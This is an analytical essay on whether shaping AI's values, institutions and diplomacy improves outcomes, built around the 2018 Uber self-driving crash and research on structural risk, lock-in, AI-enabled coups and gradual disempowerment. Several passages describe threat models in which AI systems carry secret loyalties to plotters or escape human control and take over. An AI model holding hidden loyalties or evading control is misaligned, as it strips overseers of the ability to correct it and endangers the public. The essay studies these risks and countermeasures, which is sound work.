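# Shaping the values, institutions and diplomacy around AI: whether it improves outcomes, and how it can be done

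## What the context of AI is and how it affects outcomes

The context of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of values, institutions and relations between states in which people build and use AI systems. The term excludes the systems themselves and laws written for AI. The context includes, for example, a company's habit of dismissing warnings, a government's ability to notice a new hazard, and trust between rival states. People who work on the context hope to improve AI's outcomes by changing these things, sometimes through work that doesn't involve AI. Whether the context matters as much as engineering or regulation is an open question, and the evidence is uneven.

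On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if the software failed. Investigators examined the crash in unusual detail.

### The crash in Tempe

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use the crash to argue that the context of a technology can cause harm that at first looks like a technical fault. They write that commentators initially blamed the car's poor vision. Later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt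 they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

Nine months after that essay, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates transport accidents for the US government and does not assign legal blame. Its findings support the general picture but correct much of the detail.

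The first commentators were partly right about the car's vision. Its radar detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but the software never classed the object as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at each switch it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it kept starting over even though the woman was walking steadily across the road. The software also wasn't designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It registered a coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

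The car also had two emergency braking systems, which the shorter account treats as one. Uber's own software was designed to wait one second in an emergency, so that a false alarm could clear or the human could take over. After that it braked hard only if a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) could still avoid the collision altogether. In Tempe it could not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The other system was the automatic emergency braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted at the factory. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, assuming ideal sensors and trying 20 variants of Herzberg's walk. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The claim that a working brake would have prevented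 the crash therefore holds up fairly well for Volvo's system, but not for Uber's.

The motives are less clear. Uber told the NTSB that it delayed braking because of false alarms, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. Volvo and Uber both said that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the car's brakes had no way to rank competing commands. These reasons do not involve careers or competitors.

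That part of the story comes from Business Insider, a news site that spoke to seven current and former employees and read internal emails. In November 2017, when the chief executive was expected to take a demonstration ride, a product document set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a year-end show. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They gave safety as the reason, since a sudden stop might startle other drivers, and one employee pointed out that the change would also make the ride smoother. Matousek and Bort's short companion piece, *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, reported that the decision was motivated "in part" by the wish to impress the chief executive. Both articles are cautious about the motive, and neither mentions a specific fear of looking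 bad beside rivals, though Business Insider does describe pressure to catch up with them.

The technical reasons and the pressure could both be real. By December 2018 Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on how to rank the braking commands, so the technical problems were solvable once someone made them a priority. Explanations of why nobody did so earlier still rest on testimony.

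The official record does contain a sign of pressure. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, which it told the NTSB allowed it to run more test vehicles. On the night of the crash the sole operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed these failings to inadequacies in Uber's safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously an organisation takes hazards. The unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division or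 dedicated safety manager. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes the agency's chairman, who was blunter and called the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem". Sherman's *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018) relayed a report that a leaked email had warned top management about frequent accidents before the fatal crash. That warning looks a little less damning given the NTSB's figures, because another vehicle hit Uber's in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode.

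### Telling design, law and context apart

System design covers the technical choices about an AI system, including work to make it safe and do what its makers intend. In the Tempe crash, the relevant choices were the lost tracking history, the one-second delay and the disabled Volvo brake. Uber changed all of these afterwards. In Uber's own simulation, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

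AI law means binding rules aimed at AI developers, systems or uses, and very little of it applied in Arizona. As of November 2019, the federal government had set no safety standard for automated driving, and disabling Volvo's brake broke no federal rule. Developers could send the federal road safety regulator a voluntary safety assessment. The NTSB counted 16 that had done so, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. A company testing in Arizona with a person in the car did not have to submit anything.

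The rest of the story is context: the missing safety staff, the recordings nobody watched, the upcoming demonstration, and the bonuses that Business Insider's sources said some staff received for hitting milestones quickly.

A change in any of the three might have saved Herzberg: a better tracker, a permit that required two operators, or a supervisor who watched the recordings. The case therefore can't rank them, but it does show how they connect. Poor risk management allowed software with a known weakness onto a public road at night. The law also depended on local conditions. Uber had been testing in both Arizona and Pennsylvania. After the crash, Pennsylvania officials published testing guidance and told the NTSB that the events in Tempe had strongly influenced it. Arizona suspended Uber but left its requirements for everyone else unchanged. The difference presumably lies in the states'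 officials and politics, which the NTSB did not investigate.

### Risk that comes from structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to fill a gap in how analysts classify AI risks. Analysts usually divide the risks into misuse and accidents, which focuses attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. The remedies then target that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on access or more careful engineers.

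Zwetsloot and Dafoe's alternative is structural risk, which arises from the incentives and environment actors face. Their test is to imagine one actor behaving differently and ask whether the danger goes away. With a lone criminal it mostly does, but a structural risk would remain largely unchanged. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may be more worth studying than whatever set off the slide. They also mention the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables meant governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended, but on one reading, which historians still dispute, the timetables helped to bring on and widen a war that few governments wanted.

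AI and its context affect each other. AI can change the incentives people face, as in the case of nuclear deterrence, which works only while each side can still retaliate after being attacked. If AI makes it much easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, a state may doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike. It would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. War could follow even if no AI system took part in the fighting, malfunctioned or was misused. This scenario is an illustration, and its plausibility remains to be seen. Similar reasoning applies to cyber operations if AI helps attackers more than defenders, and to monopoly, lost jobs and eroded privacy.

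Incentives also change how people build and use AI. Uber is the domestic example, and autonomous weapons are the international one. Robert Work, a former US defence official, knew the accident risks of such weapons well but still expected the United States to build them if adversaries did so and left it at "an operational disadvantage". Within a country, a legislature or a court can change the incentives for every company at once. No authority can do this between countries, so states would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, then find the technical means to monitor compliance and the political will to punish violations. AI and incentives can also reinforce each other. If AI makes rivals nervous, each has a reason to deploy its next system sooner and test it less.

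The Uber crash only partly fits this definition. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg's life that night, but the definition concerns the level of risk across many nights. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, though it checked only occasionally, and the NTSB says research consistently finds that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. A new hire would have faced the same dull job, so the risk looks structural at the level of individual employees. But after the crash Uber restored the second operator, switched Volvo's brake back on and set up a safety department, all without any change in the market it competed in. The NTSB concluded that restoring the brake reduced the risk and that the other changes had begun to address the management failures. The case is therefore good evidence that an organisation's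 habits matter, but much weaker evidence that competition leaves companies no choice, and it supports no conclusion about rival states.

### Why the same rule can work or fail

AI developers respond to rules as well as to pressure, but not always as the rule-makers hoped. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) divides the ways of influencing developers into extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures, such as AI laws and most company policies, constrain or pay developers to act safely whether or not they want to. Intrinsic measures make developers want to act safely. Examples are social norms within the profession, messengers whom developers respect, messages framed to appeal to them, and stigma attached to careless work.

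Baum holds that intrinsic measures are at least as important as extrinsic ones, mainly because rules work better when people accept them. Extrinsic measures are generally designed for people who would rather not comply, so somebody has to watch them and punish violations. When people accept a rule, little enforcement is needed. Most dog owners, for example, clean up after their dogs, though hardly anyone enforces the law. People who resent a rule may do more of what it forbids. Some people believe that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more burnings, because each one would become a protest. These examples come from outside AI because there was little research on AI developers, and the second is a prediction about a ban that does not exist.

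The crash investigation contains closer examples. Pennsylvania's testing permit was voluntary, yet all six developers testing in the state applied for it. None got it straight away, and each had to supply more documents or explanations. State officials told the NTSB that developers valued the permit as a stamp of approval. California required developers to report each year how often their software disengaged and a human took control. Critics pointed out that developers could lower this number by setting the software to stay in control longer in doubtful situations, which would make the cars more dangerous. Uber's self-driving unit created a similar problem for itself by judging progress by how far its cars drove without human help. The company later conceded that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives".

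None of this is a clean test of Baum's claim. The firms in Pennsylvania may have wanted good publicity, an extrinsic reward, and the critics of California's rule described what developers could do without showing that any had done it. No comprehensive study had compared the safety results of the states' rules. The phone ban is perhaps the clearest case of a rule with little support. Uber threatened to dismiss operators who used their phones and dismissed nine of the 18 it caught, but one operator still watched television while the car was travelling at 44 mph.

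### Levers on values, institutions and diplomacy

A lever is an action that some actor can take to change the context in an intended direction. Baumann's *How can we reduce s-risks?* (2021) gives one of the broader lists of levers. It focuses on s-risks, possible futures that contain astronomical amounts of suffering, but Baumann picked many of the proposals because people with other priorities could support them too. He calls the values of future decision-makers "arguably the most fundamental determinant" of how the future goes, but he does not conclude that changing values is the best lever. That depends on how far anyone can shift a society's values, on the chance of value lock-in (a state in which one set of values or institutions becomes extremely hard to displace), and on whether the work could wait for a later generation. Clumsy advocacy might also provoke a lasting backlash.

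His political proposals include voting reform and citizens' assemblies to reduce polarisation, better standards of debate, and ways to keep people with psychopathic or sadistic traits out of high office. He adds in a footnote that the most promising governance work may have little to do with AI directly, and might consist of improving international relations in general. The table combines his proposals with professional norms from Baum's account, the safety management that Uber lacked, and Track 2 dialogue (talks between non-officials from different countries on matters their governments dispute).

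| Part of the context | Lever | Who can use it | Steps to an AI decision | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Moral advocacy, such as widening the moral circle (the beings whose interests a person or society counts) | Campaigners, writers, religious bodies | Concern spreads; people who share it reach senior posts or press those who hold them; they weigh neglected interests when deciding what AI may do | Decades for a broad shift, years for one policy |
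| Values | Professional norms | Senior researchers, professional societies, employers | Respected colleagues treat careless work as shameful; recruits learn this; engineers object to a risky test or release | Several years |
| Institutions | Safety management in a company | Executives, boards, investors | A safety department gains real authority; staff report hazards to it; managers change or stop a test | 4 to 5 years for a full system, on Uber's estimate to the NTSB; months for single fixes |
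| Institutions | Better government decision-making | Legislators, civil servants, electoral reformers | Debate grows less tribal and officials gain expertise; they notice a hazard sooner; they agree on a response | Months to hire experts, a decade or more for electoral reform |
| Institutions | Checks on power | Legislatures, courts, political parties, boards | Rules screen out or restrain dangerous leaders; others can refuse an order; no one person can force a reckless use of AI | Years to enact, longer to test |
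| Diplomacy | Track 2 dialogue | Scientists, former officials, foundations | Participants agree on what the hazard is; they brief their governments; officials take the ideas into formal talks | Months to a first meeting, years to any influence |
| Diplomacy | Better relations between states in general | Heads of government, diplomats, bodies that run trade and exchanges | Disputes ease; each side fears the other's AI less; both feel less hurry to deploy and accept checks on an agreement more readily | Years to decades, with reversals possible in weeks |

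Most of these times are guesses. Only Uber's comes from an organisation doing the work, and Uber was a single company that could hire people who had built such systems before, and for which a recent fatal accident had made the work urgent. A government or a profession would presumably take longer.

The number of steps matters as much as the time they take, since any step can fail. If an intervention needs four things to happen, each with a 70 percent chance given the ones before, it works about 24 percent of the time. However, reducing polarisation in a country or tension between two nuclear powers is worthwhile even if it never affects a decision about AI. Baumann leaves a full evaluation of his list to other work. One of the main disagreements between supporters and sceptics of this work is how to weigh the low chance of influencing AI against the wider benefits.

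### Two routes to the same place

Two research traditions study the context of AI from different starting points. Long-term strategy researchers, including Baumann, start with the largest outcomes, such as war between great powers or permanent dictatorship, and work backwards to what makes them more or less likely. Sociotechnical researchers start with harms that people suffer now, for instance when a public agency's software wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, and study the software together with the people and organisations that run it. The Tempe investigation has much in common with this second approach, and also with system safety, an engineering discipline whose practitioners look for the causes of accidents in whole organisations.

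The traditions overlap only in part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list accidental algorithmic bias among the problems that a single company or country can adequately handle alone. Many sociotechnical researchers would probably answer that such bias often begins in the institution that ordered the software and is as structural as an arms race. Baum is one of the few to offer the same proposals for both present systems and possible superintelligent ones.

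### What different kinds of evidence can establish

How much the context of AI matters is partly a question about cause and effect, and no single method answers it. Researchers can use argument to trace how an intervention could lead to an outcome and identify what would have to be true at each step, but not to establish how often this happens. Formal models are stricter because researchers modeling rival developers, for example, must specify exactly what each developer wants and knows before deriving what follows. The conclusions are certain within the model, but their reliability for real developers depends on how accurate the assumptions are.

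Accident investigators have documents, recordings and witnesses, so they can reconstruct a chain of causes that outsiders could not. But they start from disasters, so an investigator in Tempe learns nothing about companies that faced the same pressure and hurt nobody. History covers longer periods and is the only source on how long treaties or moral change take, but there are few cases and each has many causes.

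Surveys record what people say they want from AI, which is some guide to what the public would support but a poor guide to what leaders will do. Experiments are the best way to establish causation, because assigning people at random to a conversation or a message separates its effect from everything else about them. However, the effects they measure usually last days or weeks, and the participants are volunteers who don't run AI companies. Observations of companies and states since 2023 cover real decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. But causes are harder to identify because many things change at once, and the companies themselves choose much of what outsiders see.

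## Arguments for working on context and against it

Most of the case for working on the context of AI rests on argument rather than measurement. The people who make it are mainly philosophers and researchers concerned with the very long run. Their premises about power, technology and human motives are hard to test, but stating each one separately lets a critic reject one and still accept the others.

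### The values of the people in charge

Baumann's view that values are arguably the deepest influence on the future becomes an argument about AI in four steps:

1. Capable AI will help the people who direct it to get what they want.
2. What they want, and whose interests they overlook, depends on their values.
3. People alive today can change the values of some of those who will direct it.
4. Changing values today can therefore improve what people do with AI.

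Values influence decisions less than they seem to. No one has shown that Uber's engineers wanted to hurt people, yet they turned off the car's emergency manoeuvres ahead of a demonstration. Good values help only if an organisation lets people act on them, so it's doubtful that values are more fundamental than institutions.

In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), Baumann defends the premise that people can change the values that matter. He counts any effort to spread values as moral advocacy, including research, writing and campaigns. He thinks a small convinced minority could achieve a lot because some improvements require little sacrifice. Most people care rather little about farm animals, yet societies have adopted stunning before slaughter and basic welfare laws, which he believes prevent a large fraction of the suffering that would otherwise occur. His evidence that individuals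 can shift values is thinner. He cites Peter Singer, a pioneer of animal liberation, and Brian Tomasik, who drew attention to the suffering of wild animals. Both inspired many others, but he omits advocates who persuaded hardly anyone.

The values Baumann most wants to spread include concern for every being that can suffer. Animals can't vote, strike or complain, and artificial minds, if any turn out to be conscious, might be in the same position. Their welfare would depend almost entirely on whether the people in charge took it into account. If AI made it easy to create such minds in huge numbers, indifference would be enough to cause vast harm. This is the main argument for widening the moral circle before people make decisions about such minds. It depends on the unsettled question of which beings can suffer, and on people applying their concern consistently. Baumann notes that most people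 who love dogs and cats do nothing for farm animals. He also concedes that better values may not produce better actions. Many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, for example, which he thinks may be a mistake given how much wild animals suffer.

### Lock-in

An improvement in values is worth more if it lasts. The argument from value lock-in runs as follows:

1. Values and institutions have kept changing partly because rulers die, their successors think differently, and rivals, rebels and inventions upset their plans.
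2. Advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change.
3. Some of the people who hold power at that point will try to keep it, or to make their ideals permanent.
4. The values and institutions of that period could therefore last extremely long, and so could the effects of improving them beforehand.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes this case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. On their definition, value lock-in happens at a particular time if powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before it, but only a much smaller set is likely afterwards. The final values needn't be in place by then, so a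 contest between two states could count if its winner will go on to shape everything that follows.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a way to make a constitution nearly permanent. A dominant government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then build police and military robots that obey the constitution and accept the AGI's rulings in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy it. As later versions learned and changed, officials would reload the original to check that the newer versions' goals hadn't shifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever someone disputes the meaning of the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's machines would obey.

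MacAskill adds that rulers might live indefinitely, as biological people or as digital copies, and could choose the preferences of the minds that come after them, so that nobody wants to rebel. If one power dominated the world, no outside rival could upset its plans, and once inventors had discovered nearly everything, no new technology could either. Leaders could also entrench themselves gradually, using 10 secure years to secure another 20, then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means the decisive moment could come well before permanent control is possible.

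He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the future is, and that most of the reduction will come from things other than extinction or AI takeover. This is one person's judgement. The mechanisms make lock-in look feasible, but its likelihood also depends on how people choose to use them. The constitutional scheme works only if engineers can reliably give an AGI the goals they intend, so anyone who expects it to make early values last is assuming a major success in system design.

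MacAskill's hardest condition to meet is that a lasting effect must change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction. He has a reasonable argument that dictatorship meets it, because people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to face opposing views. The direction is much less clear for longer lives, because rulers who never die might entrench their prejudices or might eventually learn from their mistakes.

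### Harm from AI systems that obey

Much technical safety work aims to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Even if this work succeeded completely, it would not determine what the makers and their customers intend.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply this point to sudden seizures of power in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. If AI systems outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and cyber attack, and obey whoever controls them, a small group could stage a coup without most of the people who might refuse. The paper identifies three dangers: an AI workforce loyal to individual leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access for a few people to the capabilities a coup would need. Davidson and his colleagues think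 that the most likely plotters are heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

MacAskill discusses countermeasures to coups in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Developers could build AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and they could limit even senior executives' access. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. Some of these measures are design choices, while others would need AI law or changes to institutions. The danger of coups is thus a good reason to think that obedient AI isn't enough, but a weaker reason to think that context is the best place to intervene. MacAskill also warns that many of his proposals could prove misguided or even harmful. For instance, some ways to stop one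 country from dominating might feed an arms race.

The same kind of loss could also happen slowly, without anyone plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without human labour and thought. That dependence gives whoever is in charge a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. If AI replaces human labour, both the steering and the dependence weaken. AI would also pursue more efficiently any goals that markets and governments already reward at people's expense. Companies that grow rich this way can then press for policies that suit them, so people's losses in the economy spread to politics and culture. Eventually people may be unable to influence outcomes or command resources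 at all.

The economic part of the argument is the most concrete. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and about 60 percent of output has gone to workers' pay for over a century. People can buy coffee because they earn money from their own work and because others find it worthwhile to grow, ship and pour it. A firm that insists on human approval for each investment might lose to a rival that lets AI decide. Workers who expect AI to surpass them at a skill have less reason to learn it, which makes their replacement more likely. A state that relies on taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild version, in which people stay rich but lose influence over the economy, from a severe one in which they can't afford land, energy or food. Each step could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

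Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' story includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out organised resistance, conflict and changes of attitude. How people interpret a technology can matter as much as what it does. Customers who believe a bank is failing will withdraw their money and ruin it, even if its finances were sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could likewise cause major social upheaval before the AI exists.

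Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that the companies that profit would use their wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. Jedlička relies on historical parallels, which he describes as mainly heuristic, and every past resistance movement took place in an economy that still needed human workers. They disagree mainly about whether people would organise while the economy still needed their work. If Jedlička is right, gradual disempowerment is less likely, but the case for working on the context gets stronger, because people's attitudes and organisations could change the outcome.

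### MacAskill's calculation

The arguments so far suggest that safe, obedient AI isn't sufficient for a good future, but they don't show how much depends on what else is needed. MacAskill (2025) estimates this in *Better Futures*. He treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F). S is the probability of avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other near-total loss of value this century. F is how good the future will be on average if humanity avoids such a loss, as a percentage of the best future it could feasibly reach.

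His illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80 percent for survival and 10 percent for flourishing. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Keeping survival at 80 percent but making the future perfect if we survive would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

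The ratio is very sensitive to its inputs. With survival at 99 percent and flourishing at 1 percent, it is 9,801. The most cautious inputs in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, are 65 percent for survival and 50 percent for flourishing, which give a ratio of 1.9. MacAskill's low figure for flourishing comes from his view that the best futures are a narrow target and that people are unlikely to converge on it. A reader who thinks that any free and prosperous society would be close to ideal should choose a much higher number. The supplement also assumes that the future is good on balance. People who expect it to contain more suffering than happiness can't use the calculation in this form, because a higher chance of survival would then count as a loss.

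Even with the right inputs, the 36 to 1 ratio compares the gain from a perfect future with the gain from certain survival, and leaves out how hard each is to achieve. In practice, work can close only a small part of either gap. Suppose a budget could close either 1 percent of the gap in survival or 0.01 percent of the gap in flourishing. The survival work would gain 0.02 points and the flourishing work 0.0072, so the survival work would gain almost three times as much. Survival work is the better choice whenever the share of the survival gap that a budget would close is more than 36 times the share of the flourishing gap that it would close.

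Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. A foundation can pay for safety research or protective equipment on its own, whereas rights for AI systems or rules for space require agreement from many others, some of whom would lose out. Forethought also guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two considerations roughly cancel. But if it is 100 times less tractable and only 10 times more neglected, the ratio of 36 falls to 3.6 and the cautious ratio of 1.9 falls to 0.19, which would make survival work about five times better. MacAskill claims only that work on flourishing and work on survival are roughly comparable, and he calls tractability the strongest argument against his view.

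Improving flourishing is also different from working on context. MacAskill thinks one promising way to improve flourishing is to give AI systems good values of their own, which is a matter of system design. Safety culture and diplomacy are part of the context, but they mostly serve survival. MacAskill's calculation is a reason to care about what happens after humanity avoids disaster, but it can't show whether engineers, legislators or diplomats are best placed to help.

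### Context against design

A direct comparison needs different factors. Suppose, for illustration, that a good outcome requires that safe methods exist (probability 0.8), that developers adopt them (0.5), and that the people in charge then use AI well (0.5). The chance of a good outcome is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.20. Better research that adds 0.1 to the first factor raises that chance to 0.225, while adding 0.1 to either adoption or good use raises it to 0.24.

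The difference comes only from the starting numbers. In a product, the gain from raising one factor is proportional to the product of the others, so the lowest factor is the most valuable to improve. If safe methods had a probability of 0.4 and the other two factors had 0.8, adding 0.1 to methods would gain twice as much as adding it to either of the others. In the original example, a point of adoption yields 1.6 times as much as a point of methods, so a funder should still choose research on methods if a point of adoption costs more than 1.6 times as much. Adoption also isn't purely a matter of context, because a law can require it.

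The example further assumes that each factor stays put while another moves. The table shows some ways this could fail, again with invented numbers.

| Change | Safe methods exist | Developers adopt them | People use AI well | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| Better methods | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| More adoption | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
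| Better methods that are also cheaper to adopt | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.248 |
| Better methods that also make a coup easier | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.203 |
| More careful institutions, which adopt more and use AI better | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.264 |

If better methods are also cheaper, designing them does more good than increasing adoption alone. If reliable obedience tempts someone to seize power, nearly all the benefit of better methods disappears. Institutions that are careful in general could improve several factors at once. This is probably the best argument for giving context equal weight, but it depends on how far their effects actually spread across those factors.

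Forethought's supplement gives an example in which the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the value of the future rise together. The world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent, and a future without catastrophe is worth 19 percent of its potential. If it is badly run, the risk is 38 percent and that future is worth 1 percent. These average out to MacAskill's figures of an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and a future worth 10 percent of its potential. But anyone who prevents a catastrophe is 95 percent likely to be in the badly run world, so the future they save has an expected value of 1.9 percent rather than 10. On these numbers, removing all the risk adds about 0.4 percentage points of potential value instead of 2, while making sure that the world is well run adds about 9. Forethought made up the figures to illustrate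 the effect, and the example is persuasive only to the extent that good government goes with both safety and a better future. Forethought also gives a reason for a link in the opposite direction. If computers can in principle do far more than current methods get out of them, AI takeover is more likely, but the future saved by preventing it is also worth more.

### Whether the effects would survive

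If AI systems escape human control and pursue their own goals, human values may no longer affect what happens. Baumann accepts this and lists the continued influence of human values as one of the assumptions his case needs. One reply is that context affects whether control fails. A developer that ignores warnings is more likely to release a dangerous system, and people persuaded by advocates may go on to work on AI safety.

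A less common reply is that values would still matter after a takeover. MacAskill points out that an AI that displaced humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who calls the takeover a disaster is already judging one civilisation to be worse than another. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* goes further and suggests that developers might be able to prevent an uncontrolled AI from having actively terrible values, even if they can't make it obey. But that would be technical work, so it adds little to the case for moral advocacy or diplomacy. The objection therefore substantially weakens the argument from decision-makers' values, but it has much less force against work on safety culture or rivalry between states, because that work is partly meant to prevent a takeover.

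Critics also doubt that changes in values last. Many causes that advocates promoted are now forgotten, and advocacy can provoke a backlash. On a deterministic view of history, technology changes values and advocacy does not. Baumann answers that values could also influence technology, as when concern for animals speeds up the development of cultivated meat. He adds that his case doesn't require changes in values to be permanent. Someone whom advocates persuade this decade might influence an important decision about AI in the next, even if society's values later drift back.

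Lock-in would be a stronger answer if it were likely to happen soon. *How can we influence the long-term future?* gives less than a 50 percent chance that the balance of power and values will settle within 1,000 years, assuming humanity survives. The essay explicitly doubts that advanced AI is near, so anyone who expects AGI within a few decades should put the chance higher than this guess. It still recommends acting as though people today can influence the final state, because little would be lost by trying if they can't. It concedes that this resembles Pascal's wager. It also says that new technology could compress thousands of years of change into a short period, which would give people alive today more influence. A reader replied in the comments that if events move that fast, humans have probably already lost most of their power.

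### Time and money

Short timelines may be the most practical objection. Forethought points out that AI safety and AI governance took many years to grow into serious fields, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could arrive before newer areas do the same. It thinks the newer areas look comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will start within ten years at over 1 in 3. That's high enough to count heavily against projects that take a generation, but there is still a fair chance of having more than ten years.

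Supporters reply that people can start on small present-day versions of later problems. In space law, for example, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for much larger claims. Technical safety researchers did the same when they began testing methods on existing systems, hoping the methods would carry over to stronger ones. The reply is weaker for moral advocacy, which is among the slowest ways to influence outcomes. If timelines are short, it makes sense to favour quicker ways, such as appointing a safety manager.

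The dispute over funding depends on the distinction between broad and targeted work. Broad work improves society's general ability to handle problems, for instance by making politics less tribal. Targeted work addresses one specific AI problem, such as the danger that one company supplies all of an army's AI. An advantage of broad work is that it doesn't require a detailed forecast. Baumann argues that compassionate people will probably do something useful whatever happens, while a technical project may focus on the wrong technology.

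But broad work already has plenty of supporters. Baumann quotes Max Daniel as saying that values spreading is crowded because many religious, political and philosophical groups compete for attention. Baumann replies that other groups get in the way only if they are trying to win over the same people, though he admits that people often keep the first values they encounter. Forethought answers that parts of a crowded field can still be neglected. Many people work against autocracy, for example, but very few work on AI-enabled military coups. A sensible proposal might also meet little opposition on issues where hardly anyone has taken a position, such as the ownership of resources beyond the solar system.

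Forethought expects concern for survival to attract much more money eventually. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. There is no comparable demand for fairness to artificial minds. Forethought recognises that this lack of demand also weakens its own case, because a cause that few people care about is harder to advance.

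These replies defend targeted work on the context much better than they defend broad work. A donation to reduce polarisation, for example, adds to a large existing effort and may never influence a decision about AI. Baumann says he is "fairly agnostic" about whether advocacy is better than direct work on technology, and suggests combining them by trying to influence the values of the people who build the technology.

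### Backlash, and who gets to choose

Advocacy can make things worse. Baumann gives the example of the Westboro Baptist Church, an American group whose campaign against gay people may have created more activists on the other side. He also warns that if an altruistic movement to widen the moral circle provoked severe conflict, the conflict itself might cause enormous suffering. Advocates may also harden their own opinions. In *Why Moral Advocacy Leads to Polarization and Proselytization*, Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues study people who argue for a view they already hold, and compare moral arguments with practical ones to find out why moral arguments polarise.

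Baumann replies that the danger depends on how people advocate, and that many people can disagree with an idea without fighting for its opposite. In 2017 he wrote that no movement existed to oppose concern for animals or effective altruism, the effort to do as much good as possible on the basis of evidence. That is limited reassurance, because people have no reason to organise against an idea that has no power. Rights for AI systems might cost the systems' owners a great deal of money, and Forethought expects that people could oppose such rights out of self-interest. The moral circle may therefore be hardest to widen in the cases where the argument for widening it is strongest.

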